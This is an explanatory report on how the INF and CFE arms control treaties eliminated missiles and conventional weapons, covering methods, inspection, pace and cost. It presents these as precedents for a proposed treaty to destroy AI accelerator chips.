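# Scale, cost and pace of weapons elimination under the INF and CFE treaties, and what they imply for destroying AI chips

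## The two treaties and how destroyed weapons are counted

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 (INF Treaty) and the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe of 1990 (CFE Treaty) are arms control agreements from the end of the Cold War. Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, 2,692 according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. Under the CFE Treaty, states in Europe and North America removed about 50,000 tanks, guns, armored vehicles, aircraft and helicopters from their official counts. Foreign inspectors could watch the work under both treaties. Neither treaty operates today. The United States left the INF Treaty in August 2019. Russia withdrew from the CFE Treaty in 2023, and the NATO members suspended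 their participation later that year, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit.

Some people now propose a treaty of this kind for AI accelerators, the processors built for training and running AI models, such as data-center GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs. Training the most capable models takes very large numbers of these chips, and inspectors can count chips, unlike software, so the proposers hope that destroying them would limit how fast anyone could build more powerful AI. The missile and tank programs are the obvious precedents for how long this would take and what it would cost, but their totals do not measure exactly what a reader might assume.

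### What each treaty required

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987, and it took effect on 1 June 1988. It gave each country 18 months to eliminate its shorter-range missiles (500 to 1,000 kilometers) and three years to eliminate its intermediate-range ones (1,000 to 5,500 kilometers) (Reagan Library, 1987). Each country also had to eliminate launchers, launch canisters and training missiles, and to stop production and flight tests as soon as the treaty took effect. Within 90 days, each had to move all its deployed shorter-range missiles to elimination sites and keep them there until they were eliminated.

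Unlike the INF Treaty, which eliminated all the weapons it covered, the CFE Treaty set ceilings. Twenty-two states signed it in Paris on 19 November 1990, divided into two groups, NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. According to the treaty text on the Federation of American Scientists' site, each group could have up to 20,000 battle tanks, 30,000 armored combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. The members of each group then divided its allowance among themselves.

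Whatever a state held above its own share was its reduction liability, the number of items it had to reduce. The treaty fixed a minimum for it in each category:

liability ≥ (holdings at signature or at entry into force, whichever is greater) − (the state's maximum level)

A hypothetical state with 5,000 tanks at signature, 4,800 when the treaty took effect and a maximum level of 4,000 would have owed at least 1,000 reductions, because the calculation used the greater of the two holdings. This prevented states from shrinking their liability by disposing of tanks out of sight between the two dates.

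Each state had to complete 25 percent of its liability in every category by month 16, 60 percent by month 28 and all of it by month 40. The 40 months began with a 120-day baseline validation period, in which inspectors checked the declared holdings and each state could run reductions at no more than two sites at once. Three 12-month reduction years followed, in which each state could use up to 20 sites at once. The states counted the 40 months from 17 July 1992, when they began to apply the treaty provisionally, rather than from its entry into force, which NTI dates to 9 November 1992. *The Implementation of Conventional Arms Control Agreements* (Wallner, 1997) gives the final deadline as 16 November 1995.

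| Treaty | Time allowed | Date | Required by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF | 18 months | 1 December 1989 | No shorter-range missiles or launchers |
| INF | 29 months | 1 November 1990 | Intermediate-range missiles, deployed and stored, for at most 200 warheads on each side |
| INF | 3 years | 1 June 1991 | No intermediate-range missiles or launchers |
| CFE | 16 months | November 1993 | 25 percent of each reduction liability |
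| CFE | 28 months | November 1994 | 60 percent |
| CFE | 40 months | November 1995 | 100 percent |

Inspectors need less evidence to show that a state has broken a total ban than to show that it has exceeded a ceiling. The INF Treaty was a ban, so a single SS-20 (the main Soviet intermediate-range missile) found anywhere in the Soviet Union after June 1991 would have been a violation. The CFE Treaty set ceilings, so inspectors who found a T-72 tank in Ukraine also needed a count of all the other tanks under the same ceiling to establish a violation.

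### Elimination and reduction

The INF Treaty used "elimination" to mean making a missile or launcher permanently unusable by an agreed procedure. For most ballistic missiles, the owner burned or blew up the rocket stages and crushed the front section. For a cruise missile, the owner sliced the airframe lengthwise and cut off the wings and tail. Many of the cuts had to be made away from assembly joints so that nobody could bolt the pieces back together. The standard varied with the item. The Americans had to cut the chassis of a Pershing II launcher in half. For an SS-20 launcher, the Soviets had to remove only the missile-handling gear, the leveling supports, and a piece at least 0.78 meters long from the back of the chassis, so most of the truck survived.

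The figure of 2,692 includes only missiles, and the INF Treaty did not require either country to dismantle any nuclear warheads. The protocol on elimination let the owner remove the warhead device and the guidance elements before a missile reached the elimination site, where the front section was crushed without them. The interim limit for month 29 was measured in warheads, but the treaty calculated these by assigning a fixed number to each type of missile.

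Some missiles could count as eliminated without going through the normal procedure. Each side could place up to 15 on static display with the propellant removed. In the first six months, it could launch up to 100 intermediate-range missiles, one at a time and at least six hours apart. A missile lost in an accident also counted if the owner reported the loss within 48 hours.

The CFE Treaty's term, "reduction", is much looser. It means removing an item from a country's weapons count by an agreed method, most commonly destruction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* describes four ways to destroy a tank: cutting it up, blowing it up, squeezing the hull and turret until each is at least 20 percent narrower, or dropping a steel wrecking ball on it until the hull cracks in three places. The owner had to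 present the hull, turret and main gun and could keep most of the rest. For a combat aircraft, the owner had to present the fuselage and could reuse the engines.

Instead of destroying weapons, a state could convert tanks and armored vehicles into bulldozers, fire engines or other civilian machines. It could also put items on display, use them as ground targets, or turn aircraft into classroom equipment. Some armed trainer aircraft could be reclassified as unarmed trainers and some attack helicopters recategorized, and these kept flying. The protocol capped most of these routes, but most caps were percentages of the state's maximum level rather than its liability, so they covered a larger share of the liability than the percentages suggest. The invented state above, with a maximum level of 4,000 tanks and a liability of 1,000, could convert 228 tanks (5.7 percent of 4,000), use 100 as targets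 (2.5 percent), display 40 (1 percent) and write off 60 to accidents (1.5 percent), for a total of 428, over two-fifths of its liability.

Most of those 428 tanks would still have needed cutting with a torch. Before conversion, workers had to remove the turret, cut the gun tube in two and take off part of the hull's top armor, and a tank converted into a target lost the hull sections that held its final drives. The labor of converting a tank was therefore fairly close to that of destroying one, while reclassifying a trainer aircraft took far less labor than destroying it.

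The treaty also let a state lower its liability without carrying out any reductions, if another member of its group raised its holdings or liability by the same amount. Wallner reports that Germany met a substantial part of its liability by selling or giving weapons to NATO allies.

### From declaration to signed report

Despite these differences, an item normally went through the same steps under both treaties. First, the owner declared what it had. The INF parties listed the location of every missile and launcher they had as of 1 November 1987, and had to update the list within 30 days of the treaty taking effect. The CFE states exchanged figures on their holdings when they signed, declared their reduction sites when the treaty took effect, and stated their reduction liabilities within 30 days after that.

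Baseline inspections came next. Between 30 and 90 days after the INF Treaty took effect, each side could send teams to the other's listed bases, support facilities and elimination sites to check the declared numbers against what was there. The CFE states used their 120-day opening period for the same purpose. Later verification depended on these inspections, because witnessing destruction proves little if nobody knows how many items there were at the start.

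The owner then moved the items to a declared site. Under the INF treaty, intermediate-range missiles left their deployment areas in complete units, such as a Pershing II battery or an SS-20 regiment. Any move had to finish within 25 days, and the owner afterwards reported the missiles' locations during the move at intervals of four days or less. Shorter-range missiles and their launchers had to go to separate sites at least 1,000 kilometers apart. The other side normally got 30 days' notice before an elimination began. The CFE inspection rules, which appear in the Federation of American Scientists' *Challenge Inspection Within Specified Areas*, organized the work in batches. A state announced each reporting period of 30 to 90 days at least 15 days before it began, and gave the site, the estimated number and type of items, where they came from and the method it would use.

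Inspectors under both treaties identified the items at the site. An INF inspector recorded the type and number of items immediately before the elimination procedure started and could look inside launch canisters. CFE inspectors could write down factory serial numbers or put their own marks on the equipment, and the host kept a register of each item's serial number and the dates work on it began and ended.

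The INF Treaty required each party to inspect the other's eliminations, with teams of up to 20 people. The CFE Treaty gave parties the right to inspect, which the host could not refuse, but did not require them to use it. In practice, few CFE teams stayed for a whole elimination period. An account on the Federation of American Scientists' site describes staying as "an impractical and unnecessary expense" and says that a team typically came at the start to record serial numbers or mark the equipment. The host had to keep the cut pieces available for at least three days after the period ended, so inspectors could match the numbers then. INF inspectors could therefore confirm that they had seen the process, while CFE inspectors often confirmed only what they had seen of the equipment before and after. The CFE method uses far fewer inspector-days per item but depends on trusting the serial numbers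 and marks.

The last step was paperwork. The INF team leader and a representative of the host confirmed the type and number of items in writing, and the host sent formal notice within 48 hours. A missile counted as eliminated only after that. CFE inspectors and their escorts signed a standard report before the team left, and the host notified all the other states within seven days of finishing the batch.

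### The On-Site Inspection Agency

The United States created the On-Site Inspection Agency (OSIA) to inspect Soviet sites and escort Soviet inspectors at American ones. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A New Treaty, A New Agency*, Reagan ordered the Secretary of Defense on 15 January 1988 to set up the agency, about five weeks after signing the INF Treaty. Deputy Defense Secretary William Taft formally established it on 26 January, and Brigadier General Roland Lajoie became its first director, according to the same source. The reference entry *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* reports an initial staff of 40 and more than 230 on-site inspections in the first year. The agency later took on the CFE Treaty too, according to the U.S. Government Manual's *On-Site Inspection Agency* (1996).

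A summary on the Federation of American Scientists' site credits OSIA with 452 INF inspections from July 1988 onward and with escorting 270 foreign teams. Only some of those inspections were to observe the destruction of missiles. NTI's *Treaty on Elimination of Intermediate-Range and Shorter-Range Missiles Between USA and USSR* lists five types of INF inspection: baseline, elimination, closeout (to confirm that a base had shut down), short-notice visits under an annual quota, and permanent monitoring at the gates of one missile plant in each country. The 452 covers all of these except the permanent monitoring. Much of the inspection effort went into checking that no missiles existed outside the declared total.

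### Throughput and unit cost

Throughput is the number of items destroyed per day, either at one site or across a whole program. The INF total of 2,692 missiles over the 1,095 days from June 1988 to June 1991 averages about 2.5 a day across the program. Dividing that rate by the 12 declared elimination sites does not give the capacity of a site, because some sites destroyed no missiles. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Elimination Inspections* shows that three of them (Hausen in West Germany, Stan'kovo and Sarny in the Soviet Union) handled only launchers. A calendar average also includes days when nothing was destroyed, so it is a lower bound on what a site could do on a working day.

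Unit cost, the cost per item destroyed, means little without the price year and a list of what it covers. Cutting or burning the weapons may be a small part of the total, which also includes transport, site preparation, debris removal and hosting inspectors. Under the treaties, these costs fell on several budgets. During an INF elimination inspection, the host provided the visitors' meals, lodging and local transport, while the visitors' government paid for fuel and servicing for their aircraft. At the permanently monitored missile plants, the visitors' government paid for everything. An inspection agency's budget therefore omits part of the cost of inspection, and an army depot's bill for destroying a missile may omit nearly all of that cost.

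Wallner puts the cost of the German reductions at more than 100 million Deutschmarks. Dividing that by Germany's whole liability understates the cost of destroying each weapon, because allies took some of the surplus tanks and guns, which Germany then did not have to destroy.

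## The Soviet Union's 1,846 missiles at eight sites

The Soviet Union owned 1,846 of the 2,692 missiles, a little over two-thirds. Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, OSIA's official history, lists six types. The 654 SS-20s worried NATO most because they were mobile, carried three warheads each and, according to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, could reach about 5,000 kilometers. The SS-12 (718 missiles) and the SS-23 (239) were the shorter-range types. The SS-4 (149) and SS-5 (6) were older, liquid-fueled missiles, and the SSC-X-4 (80) was a cruise missile that the Soviet Union had tested but never deployed.

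Each of the eight elimination sites did one kind of work.

| Site | What it destroyed | Method | Dates | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kapustin Yar, southern Russia | 582 SS-20s | Explosion | 22 July 1988 to 12 May 1991 | 0.6 |
| Saryozek, Kazakhstan | 718 SS-12s, 239 SS-23s | Explosion | 1 August 1988 to 27 October 1989 | 2.1 |
| Chita and Kansk, Siberia | 72 SS-20s | Launching | 25 August to 30 November 1988 at the latest | At least 0.7 (both sites together) |
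| Lesnaya, Belarus | 149 SS-4s, 6 SS-5s | Cutting | Finished 22 May 1990 | At least 0.2 |
| Jelgava, Latvia | 80 SSC-X-4s and their launchers | Cutting | Finished 5 October 1988 | At least 1.1 (missiles) |
| Sarny, Ukraine | 499 SS-20 launchers, plus transporters | Cutting | Finished 28 May 1991 | At least 0.5 (launchers) |
| Stan'kovo, Belarus | About 237 SS-12 and SS-23 launchers | Cutting | Finished 27 October 1989 | At least 0.5 |

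These averages use calendar days. Harahan gives no starting date for the last four sites, so their averages run from 22 July 1988, the day of the first Soviet elimination at any site. Their true rates were probably higher. The launcher count for Stan'kovo is the one the Soviet Union declared in November 1987, as Richter reports it.

The type of fuel largely explains how the missiles were destroyed. The SS-20, SS-12 and SS-23 burned solid fuel, which crews cannot drain out of a rocket. The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* let the Soviet Union either blow these missiles up or burn their stages, and it chose explosives. At Lesnaya, where the missiles had liquid-fuel tanks, crews cut off the engine nozzles and then cut every propellant tank and instrument compartment in two. They also crushed the front sections of the SS-4s. The treaty allowed only six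 months to eliminate missiles that a country had tested but never deployed, and crews at Jelgava finished cutting up the cruise missiles there almost two months early.

The Soviets eliminated the launchers, the heavy trucks that carried, raised and fired the missiles, at Sarny and Stan'kovo. Most of each truck survived elimination and could then go to a civilian owner. By April 1988, a factory in Odessa had designed an 80-tonne crane to fit the SS-20 chassis, according to *Soviet Reports on Missile Removal, Destruction* (1988), a collection of Soviet news reports translated by the US government's Foreign Broadcast Information Service.

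### Launching at Chita and Kansk

The Soviet Union eliminated 72 SS-20s by firing them, without warheads, from two bases in Siberia. The first launches took place on 25 August 1988, and the treaty allowed this method only until 30 November.

The treaty banned flight tests, and several of the launch rules look designed to stop a country from using an elimination launch as a test. Neither side could transmit or recover data from the missile, apart from unencrypted signals for range safety. Every stage had to ignite, the missile had to come down in an existing impact area, and nobody could use it as a practice target for missile interceptors. An inspector confirmed the type of missile by eye immediately before each launch.

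In *The INF Treaty*, a talk given about a year into the program, OSIA's first director, Lajoie, says that all 72 missiles lifted off on time and the Soviets needed none of their standby missiles. A Soviet officer insisted to him that being launched was a missile's "natural" death. At the minimum interval of six hours, 72 launches would take about 18 days, but the Soviets spread them over as many as 97 and left 28 of their 100 permitted launches unused. The United States launched none of its missiles, because of the cost and complexity.

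### One SS-20 at Kapustin Yar

In August 1988 Lajoie led a team to Kapustin Yar, a missile test range east of Volgograd, to watch the destruction of an SS-20. During the baseline inspections that summer, Soviet officials had at first refused to take an SS-20 out of its climate-controlled canister, saying that it became too unstable outside. They later agreed, separated the missile into its two stages and let the inspectors measure and weigh both with American instruments.

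At Kapustin Yar the missile stayed in its canister. The Soviet crew had opened both ends, and the inspectors went in to take measurements and confirm it was an SS-20. Heavy rain interrupted them, and several sheltered inside the canister. Lajoie had been an army attaché in Moscow four years earlier, and he remarks that he would have been in serious trouble then for coming within 100 miles of the site.

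In the standard sequence that Lajoie describes, the inspectors certified after the measurements that they had the right missile, then withdrew to a safe distance. The demolition crew blew up the missile and its canister. The result was obvious from far away, but the inspectors still had to walk back and check that nothing usable remained. If the blast left any solid fuel, nozzles or motor casings, the crew had to burn, crush or explode those too.

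Crews destroyed the front section, which had held the warheads, separately. At the last SS-20 elimination, on 12 May 1991, the crew first crushed two front sections, along with their instrument compartments and reentry vehicles (the shells that protect warheads on the way down), and then detonated the last two missiles at about 4 p.m.

Lajoie calls the August event the first elimination, although Harahan's chronology dates the first one to 22 July. *SS-20 missiles blown up*, an NZPA-Reuter report from late August 1988, describes the Soviet army using 625 kilograms of dynamite to blow up three SS-20s at Kapustin Yar. Lajoie was probably at that blast. If three missiles per blast was typical, the site needed 194 blasts for its 582 missiles, or about one every five days.

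### The work at Saryozek

More than half of the Soviet missiles went to Saryozek, a railway station in the steppe about 200 kilometers north of Alma-Ata (now Almaty), then the capital of Soviet Kazakhstan. The missile base was about 40 kilometers from the station, and the demolition ground was in a hollow among bare clay hills. Major General G. Chuchkalov, a political officer in the local military district, said the site was chosen because it was far from large towns, already had technical facilities and staff, and was more than 1,000 kilometers from where the launchers would go, as the treaty required.

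The Foreign Broadcast Information Service's translations describe how the missiles were destroyed. Missiles from East Germany were arriving by rail by 12 March 1988, before either country had ratified the treaty. Soldiers unloaded each missile at the station, drove it to a storage area, took out its guidance system, drove it to the demolition ground and blew it up. Specialized plants elsewhere had already removed the nuclear charges. Soldiers needed only simple tools, such as wrenches and screwdrivers, to take out the guidance system, but they had to work carefully because each missile still contained tonnes of fuel and the cartridges that ignite it. The instruments went to factories that would recover their gold, silver and platinum.

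Army sappers rehearsed this on 12 April. They tied ten missiles, some of them training models, into bundles of six and four, packed dynamite around both and set them off about ten minutes apart. The rehearsal came before the treaty took effect, so these ten are not among the 957 missiles that Saryozek officially eliminated. At ten missiles a day, the site would have finished all 957 in 96 days, but it took 452, an average of 2.1 missiles a day. The explosion was a small part of the job. The missiles first had to be unloaded, dismantled, hauled and inspected, and afterwards soldiers searched the ground for metal to melt down and destroyed any leftover fuel in a second round.

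Harahan's figures by missile type suggest that the site sped up a little. It destroyed 600 SS-12s by the end of May 1989, about two a day. It destroyed the remaining 118 SS-12s and all 239 SS-23s in the next 149 days, or 2.4 a day.

Bundling also saved inspectors' time. Colonel Victor Leshchenko, a deputy head of the Soviet center that ran these eliminations, told an East German newspaper that the Americans would count and measure the missiles on the demolition ground, then watch from an observation post while the sappers placed and detonated the dynamite. Under this plan, inspectors had to identify every missile but could watch a whole bundle being destroyed at once.

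### Why the first year was the busiest

Harahan's chronology gives the number of Soviet missiles eliminated by the end of each treaty year.

| By 31 May | Cumulative total | During the year | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 945 | 945 | 2.6 |
| 1990 | 1,646 | 701 | 1.9 |
| 1991 | 1,846 | 200 | 0.5 |

The first year's average would be 3.0 if it ran from the first elimination on 22 July.

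A table elsewhere in the same book gives a different total for the first year. Its figures for each missile type add up to 1,022, because it counts all 149 SS-4s as eliminated by May 1989. That cannot be right if, as Harahan also reports, Lesnaya destroyed its last SS-4 on 22 May 1990. The Los Angeles Times (1989) put the Soviet total at 1,030 at the end of June 1989. That is plausible if the total a month earlier was 945, but if it was 1,022, work had almost stopped. If 945 is right and the rest of the table is correct, about 72 SS-4s had been eliminated by the end of the first year. The two sets of figures agree for the second and third years.

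The treaty's schedule explains most of the early rush. The Soviet Union had to eliminate its 957 shorter-range missiles within 18 months and its 80 cruise missiles within six, and it could destroy missiles by launching them only during the first six months. Together with the 72 it launched, these come to 1,109 missiles, or 60 percent of the total, in the first half of a three-year program. By the end of August 1988 the Soviets had begun work at seven of the eight sites.

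The Soviet Union had the full three years to eliminate its SS-20s and did so more evenly, with 192 eliminated in the first year (including the 72 launches), 262 in the second and 200 in the third. It could not leave the last 200 until the end of the third year, because the interim limit of 200 warheads on 1 November 1990 allowed no more than 66 SS-20s, at three warheads each. It still had all 200 at the end of May 1990, so it had to destroy at least 134 in the next five months, almost one a day. By the end of May, only Kapustin Yar and Sarny still had much to do. Harahan describes the other six sites as shut down, although one SS-4 transporter remained until October.

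Saryozek finished about a month before its deadline. At Kapustin Yar, the last SS-20s exploded only four or five days before the elimination protocol's deadline for destroying all missiles, which fell 15 days before the end of the three-year period. These dates don't show whether the sites could have worked faster, because a government with a fixed deadline has little reason to finish far ahead of it.

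### The American inspection teams

The Soviets could not eliminate any missile or launcher until an American team arrived, so the date in each 30-day notice was in effect the team's arrival date. OSIA sent 129 teams to Soviet elimination sites between 1988 and 1991, by Harahan's count. Their visits made up just under a third of the 421 inspections the United States carried out in the Soviet Union and its allies' territory in those three years.

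Dividing 1,846 missiles by 129 teams gives about 14 missiles per team. The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) counts 137 elimination inspections up to June 1994, which would make it 13.5. Both averages are too low for the teams that watched missiles being eliminated, because other teams went to Sarny and Stan'kovo and saw only launchers and transporters. Lajoie puts the Soviet total at some 6,000 accountable items, including canisters, launchers and support equipment, or about 47 per team.

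An elimination team could have up to 20 members, but Lajoie divided his 200 approved inspectors into teams of ten. An officer, usually a lieutenant colonel or a navy commander, led each team, with a civilian as deputy. The rest were two linguists, technical specialists and analysts from other government agencies, and young soldiers and airmen from the American missile units the treaty was closing down. Harahan records the size of only a few elimination visits. Nine inspectors saw the last SS-12 destroyed and ten saw the last SS-23 launchers destroyed. Twenty, including OSIA's director, went to the final SS-20 elimination, which was partly a ceremony.

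Each American team stayed until the Soviets had finished the scheduled batch. Harahan gives no average length for these visits, but Lieutenant Colonel Stephen Boyd, who escorted Soviet inspectors in the western United States, planned for elimination visits of about ten days. If the American teams also stayed ten days and had ten members each, the 129 visits took 12,900 inspector-days, or about seven per missile.

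That estimate could easily be too low. On the day of Lajoie's talk, 87 Americans were on inspection duty in the Soviet Union. Up to 30 belonged to the permanent group at the Votkinsk missile plant, leaving at least 57, enough for five or six teams at once. A year at that level would come to about 20,000 inspector-days, though some of those people were probably checking closed bases and that day may not have been typical. These figures exclude the Soviet escorts who accompanied every team.

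### Cost, pollution and local fears

It is hard to find a reliable figure for what the Soviet Union spent on eliminating its missiles. Harahan covers only the American side, where early estimates put OSIA's budget at more than $120 million a year. The Soviet press reports from early 1988 mention materials the state hoped to recover, such as precious metals, scrap and truck chassis, but give no values for them. In April 1988, M. Nazarov, from a village in the Pskov region, wrote to *Pravda* to ask how much the economy would gain from eliminating each missile, including savings on storing, moving and staffing it. The Foreign Broadcast Information Service's collection includes his letter but no answer to it.

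The available pollution figures come from Soviet officials and the state press. During the treaty negotiations, Soviet specialists blew up missiles in bundles of three and found that the main effects were the shock wave, chemical products (hydrochloric acid in particular), and fragments that fell up to several kilometers away. After the April rehearsal at Saryozek, staff of the Kazakh weather service tested the air and soil. They reported that hydrogen chloride had risen but was still well below the permitted limit, and lower than in the center of Alma-Ata on an ordinary day.

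These measurements followed the explosion of ten missiles, and Saryozek went on to destroy almost a hundred times as many. A Kazakh newspaper claimed that a week of daily explosions would release less pollution than a medium-sized thermal power station does in a month. But that compares a week with a month, so the explosions could still be dirtier per day. The collection dates from May 1988 and has no measurements from the 15 months of actual eliminations.

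People in the area were worried. Rumors spread in Alma-Ata and elsewhere in Kazakhstan that the explosions would cause heavy pollution or even an earthquake, and that they would break windows in Saryozek. At a meeting between General Chuchkalov and Kazakh writers, one participant said the army was about to blow up missiles along with their nuclear warheads near Alma-Ata. The army held a press conference on 21 March and invited scientists, local officials and journalists to watch the April explosions. Soviet newspapers then declared the fears groundless and blamed them on foreign radio stations and "irresponsible persons". A shepherd whose team had stayed three to four kilometers from a blast told one army newspaper that everything was normal.

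The translated reports mention no demonstrations. This is weak evidence that none took place, because the state controlled the newspapers and the reports end in April 1988, more than three months before the first official elimination at Saryozek.

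## The United States' 846 missiles and the cost of the INF Treaty

The United States had fewer than half as many missiles to destroy as the Soviet Union, and it left a much fuller record of the cost. Of its 846 missiles, 443 were Air Force ground-launched cruise missiles, which fly like small pilotless jets. The rest were the Army's solid-fuel ballistic missiles, 234 Pershing IIs and 169 older Pershing 1As. Only the Pershing 1A fell into the treaty's shorter-range class, so the United States had the full three years to destroy the other four-fifths of its missiles.

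These are the numbers destroyed, which differ slightly from the numbers declared. Richter lists 247 Pershing IIs in the declaration of November 1987, 13 more than the Army later destroyed. Most of the 13 may have gone on static display, which the treaty allowed.

### Burning, crushing and sawing

American crews destroyed missiles at three sites in the United States and cut up Pershing launchers at a fourth in West Germany.

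| Site | What it destroyed | Method | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longhorn Army Ammunition Plant, Texas | Pershing 1As and Pershing IIs | Burning, then crushing | 8 September 1988 to 6 May 1991 |
| Pueblo Depot Activity, Colorado | Pershing missiles | Burning, then crushing | Began in December 1988 |
| Davis-Monthan Air Force Base, Arizona | Cruise missiles and their launchers | Sawing | 18 October 1988 to 1 May 1991 |
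| Hausen, West Germany | Pershing II launchers | Cutting | 18 October 1988 to 16 April 1991 |

The Pershings arrived at Longhorn and Pueblo without their warheads and guidance packages. Crews bolted each rocket motor horizontally to a stand and fired it until all the solid fuel had burned. They crushed the empty casing and buried the remains on Army land. Lajoie says the Army considered this the safest and most efficient way to get rid of the motors.

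Several hundred people, including Vice President George Bush and almost a hundred journalists, came to Longhorn on 8 September 1988 to see the first two stages burn. Twelve Soviet inspectors had examined the stages beforehand. The last motor to burn there, in May 1991, was a nine-ton Pershing II first stage.

About half of the Pershing IIs were in West Germany when the treaty was signed, but the Army burned no motors there. Lajoie explains that the United States flew the missiles home because it did not want to give an ally a possible environmental problem. The next US-Soviet nuclear treaty, START, covered long-range weapons. *The Costs, Risks, and Benefits of Arms Control*, by the physicist Krass (1996), reports that the Defense Department prepared for START by planning to spend $62 million over three years on learning to destroy solid-fuel motors cleanly. Congress had ordered the Air Force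 to make sure that disposing of old missiles did not harm the environment. START turned out not to require the United States to destroy any missiles.

Cruise missiles were simpler to eliminate. At Davis-Monthan, the Air Force drained the fuel and sawed the missiles and their canisters in half, working around the clock, usually over a single weekend. Soviet inspectors flew in, watched for 48 hours and left, and the Air Force began preparing the next batch. Harahan records 17 elimination inspections at the base. If each one covered such a weekend, the crews cut up about 26 missiles per visit, or 13 a day. Over the whole period from October 1988 to May 1991, the average was only about one missile every two days.

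On those assumptions, the saws ran on 34 days out of 926, less than 4 percent of the time. Some visits probably lasted longer, since Boyd, the American escort leader, planned for about ten days each. But even with ten full days of cutting per visit, the site would have been idle four days out of five. This is the clearest example in the INF record of a calendar average falling far below what a site could do.

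At Hausen, workers cut up the Pershing II launchers and the Army sold the scrap. Flying the launchers to the United States would have tied up large transport planes for no benefit, because destroying steel trucks, unlike destroying rocket motors, raised no environmental concerns. The United States destroyed 165 Pershing II launchers and 123 cruise-missile launchers in all.

Escorts spent most of their effort on work other than watching missiles being destroyed. Boyd told Harahan that logistics took up about three-quarters of his own work before an inspection, as his office had to find secure quarters for the Soviet team, arrange its meals and plan its movements. Identifying the missiles could also take a while. Soviet inspectors at Davis-Monthan once spent about an hour asking why some training missiles looked different from others. One had a fuel bladder, for practicing fueling. Another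 time, they noticed that some canisters were 20 inches shorter than the ones in the official photographs. Boyd inferred that they suspected the United States of having undeclared models of the missile. The inspectors accepted the explanations and noted in their report only that the trainers were not all alike.

### Bursts and pauses

Harahan's chronology gives the American total at the end of each treaty year.

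| By 31 May | Cumulative total | During the year | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 324 | 324 | 0.9 |
| 1990 | 495 | 171 | 0.5 |
| 1991 | 846 | 351 | 1.0 |

As with the Soviet figures, a table by missile type in the same book does not quite match. It adds up to 333 for the first year because it counts all 169 Pershing 1As as eliminated by May 1989, but the Army burned the last of them on 6 July. If the other figures are right, nine Pershing 1As were left at the end of May.

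The Soviet program slowed every year, while the American one slowed in the second year and then doubled its pace, partly because the two countries had different mixes of missiles. Shorter-range missiles, which had to be eliminated within 18 months, made up half of the Soviet stock but only a fifth of the American one. The Army finished eliminating the American ones almost five months early, and the next deadline for American missiles was the interim limit of 1 November 1990.

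The withdrawal rules account for much of the stopping and starting. Intermediate-range missiles had to leave in complete units, and each move had to be finished within 25 days, so the missiles reached the American sites in batches. Each burst of destruction was followed by a quiet period while the services took the next units off duty and prepared them for transport.

The interim limit explains part of the final surge. At the end of May 1990 the United States still had 351 missiles (128 Pershing IIs and 223 cruise missiles), each with one warhead. The limit allowed 200 warheads five months later, so the United States had to destroy at least 151 missiles by then, about one a day. By mid-April 1991 it had destroyed 95.5 percent of its missiles, leaving about 38 for the last three weeks. It finished on 6 May, about ten days before the deadline for missiles.

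So the pace of American eliminations followed the treaty's calendar and the movement of military units. Limits on burning and sawing capacity do not seem to have slowed it, at least for the cruise missiles.

### What the program was expected to cost

The most detailed estimate is in *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties*, published in September 1990 by the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares cost estimates for the US Congress. The program had been running for more than two years by then, so the estimate rests partly on experience. All its figures are in 1990 dollars and cover only what the United States would pay.

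| One-time cost | Millions of 1990 dollars |
|---|---|
| Destroying the American missiles and equipment | 55 to 135 |
| Watching the Soviet eliminations | 15 to 30 |
| Baseline and closeout inspections in both countries | 25 to 80 |
| Setting up monitoring at the plant in Magna, Utah | 105 to 110 |
| Setting up monitoring at the plant in Votkinsk, Russia | 45 to 50 |
| Planning and management | 5 to 15 |
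| Research and development | 50 to 100 |
| Total | 300 to 520 |

Dividing the first line by 846 missiles gives a cost of $65,000 to $160,000 each. This somewhat overstates the cost per missile, since the same money also paid for destroying launchers and other equipment. Watching the Soviet Union destroy its 1,846 missiles cost $8,000 to $16,000 per missile.

Destruction makes up 18 percent of the total if every item costs its minimum and 26 percent if every item costs its maximum. The Congressional Budget Office expected recurring costs of $35 million to $75 million a year and a total of $775 million to $1,550 million over the treaty's life. Destroying the missiles would account for less than a tenth of that lifetime total, because inspections continued for ten years after the last missile was gone.

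The largest fixed cost was permanently monitoring one missile plant in each country, where inspectors checked that no banned missiles came out. The Soviets chose to monitor the Hercules company's plant at Magna, near Salt Lake City, which had made Pershing II rocket motors. The plant still made other motors, so a double fence had to separate the Pershing section from the rest.

Almost the whole cost of setting up at Magna went on protecting secrets from the Soviet inspectors, rather than on the fence. The Congressional Budget Office cites reports that the government spent roughly $100 million on communications security in the surrounding area so that the inspectors could not collect information unrelated to the treaty. This spending did not make either side more certain about missiles.

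Most of what the United States spent on setting up at Votkinsk went to an X-ray machine big enough to scan a missile in its railcar. The machine cost about $40 million, including research. The plant had assembled SS-20s and now assembled the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. Lajoie says the second stages of the two missiles were within six inches of being identical. The United States installed the machine because American negotiators worried that an SS-20 might leave the plant inside an SS-25 casing. Lajoie thought such cheating unlikely at Votkinsk, since it was the one Soviet site where 30 Americans lived permanently.

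The Soviet Union did not buy such a machine. Its inspectors relied on visual inspection, and many flew to the United States on Aeroflot, the Soviet airline, which saved money but gave away some of the surprise of a short-notice inspection. The two governments had the same treaty rights but chose very different levels of spending. The American estimates show what one rich and suspicious government decided to pay, so they are a poor guide to the minimum cost of inspection.

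The Congressional Budget Office tried to measure the full economic cost, which is roughly what a private firm would charge to do the same jobs with its own staff and equipment. It counted the pay of soldiers who would have been on the payroll anyway and the wear on aircraft that the Air Force already owned, so the budget did not have to grow by the full amount.

### The price of one inspection

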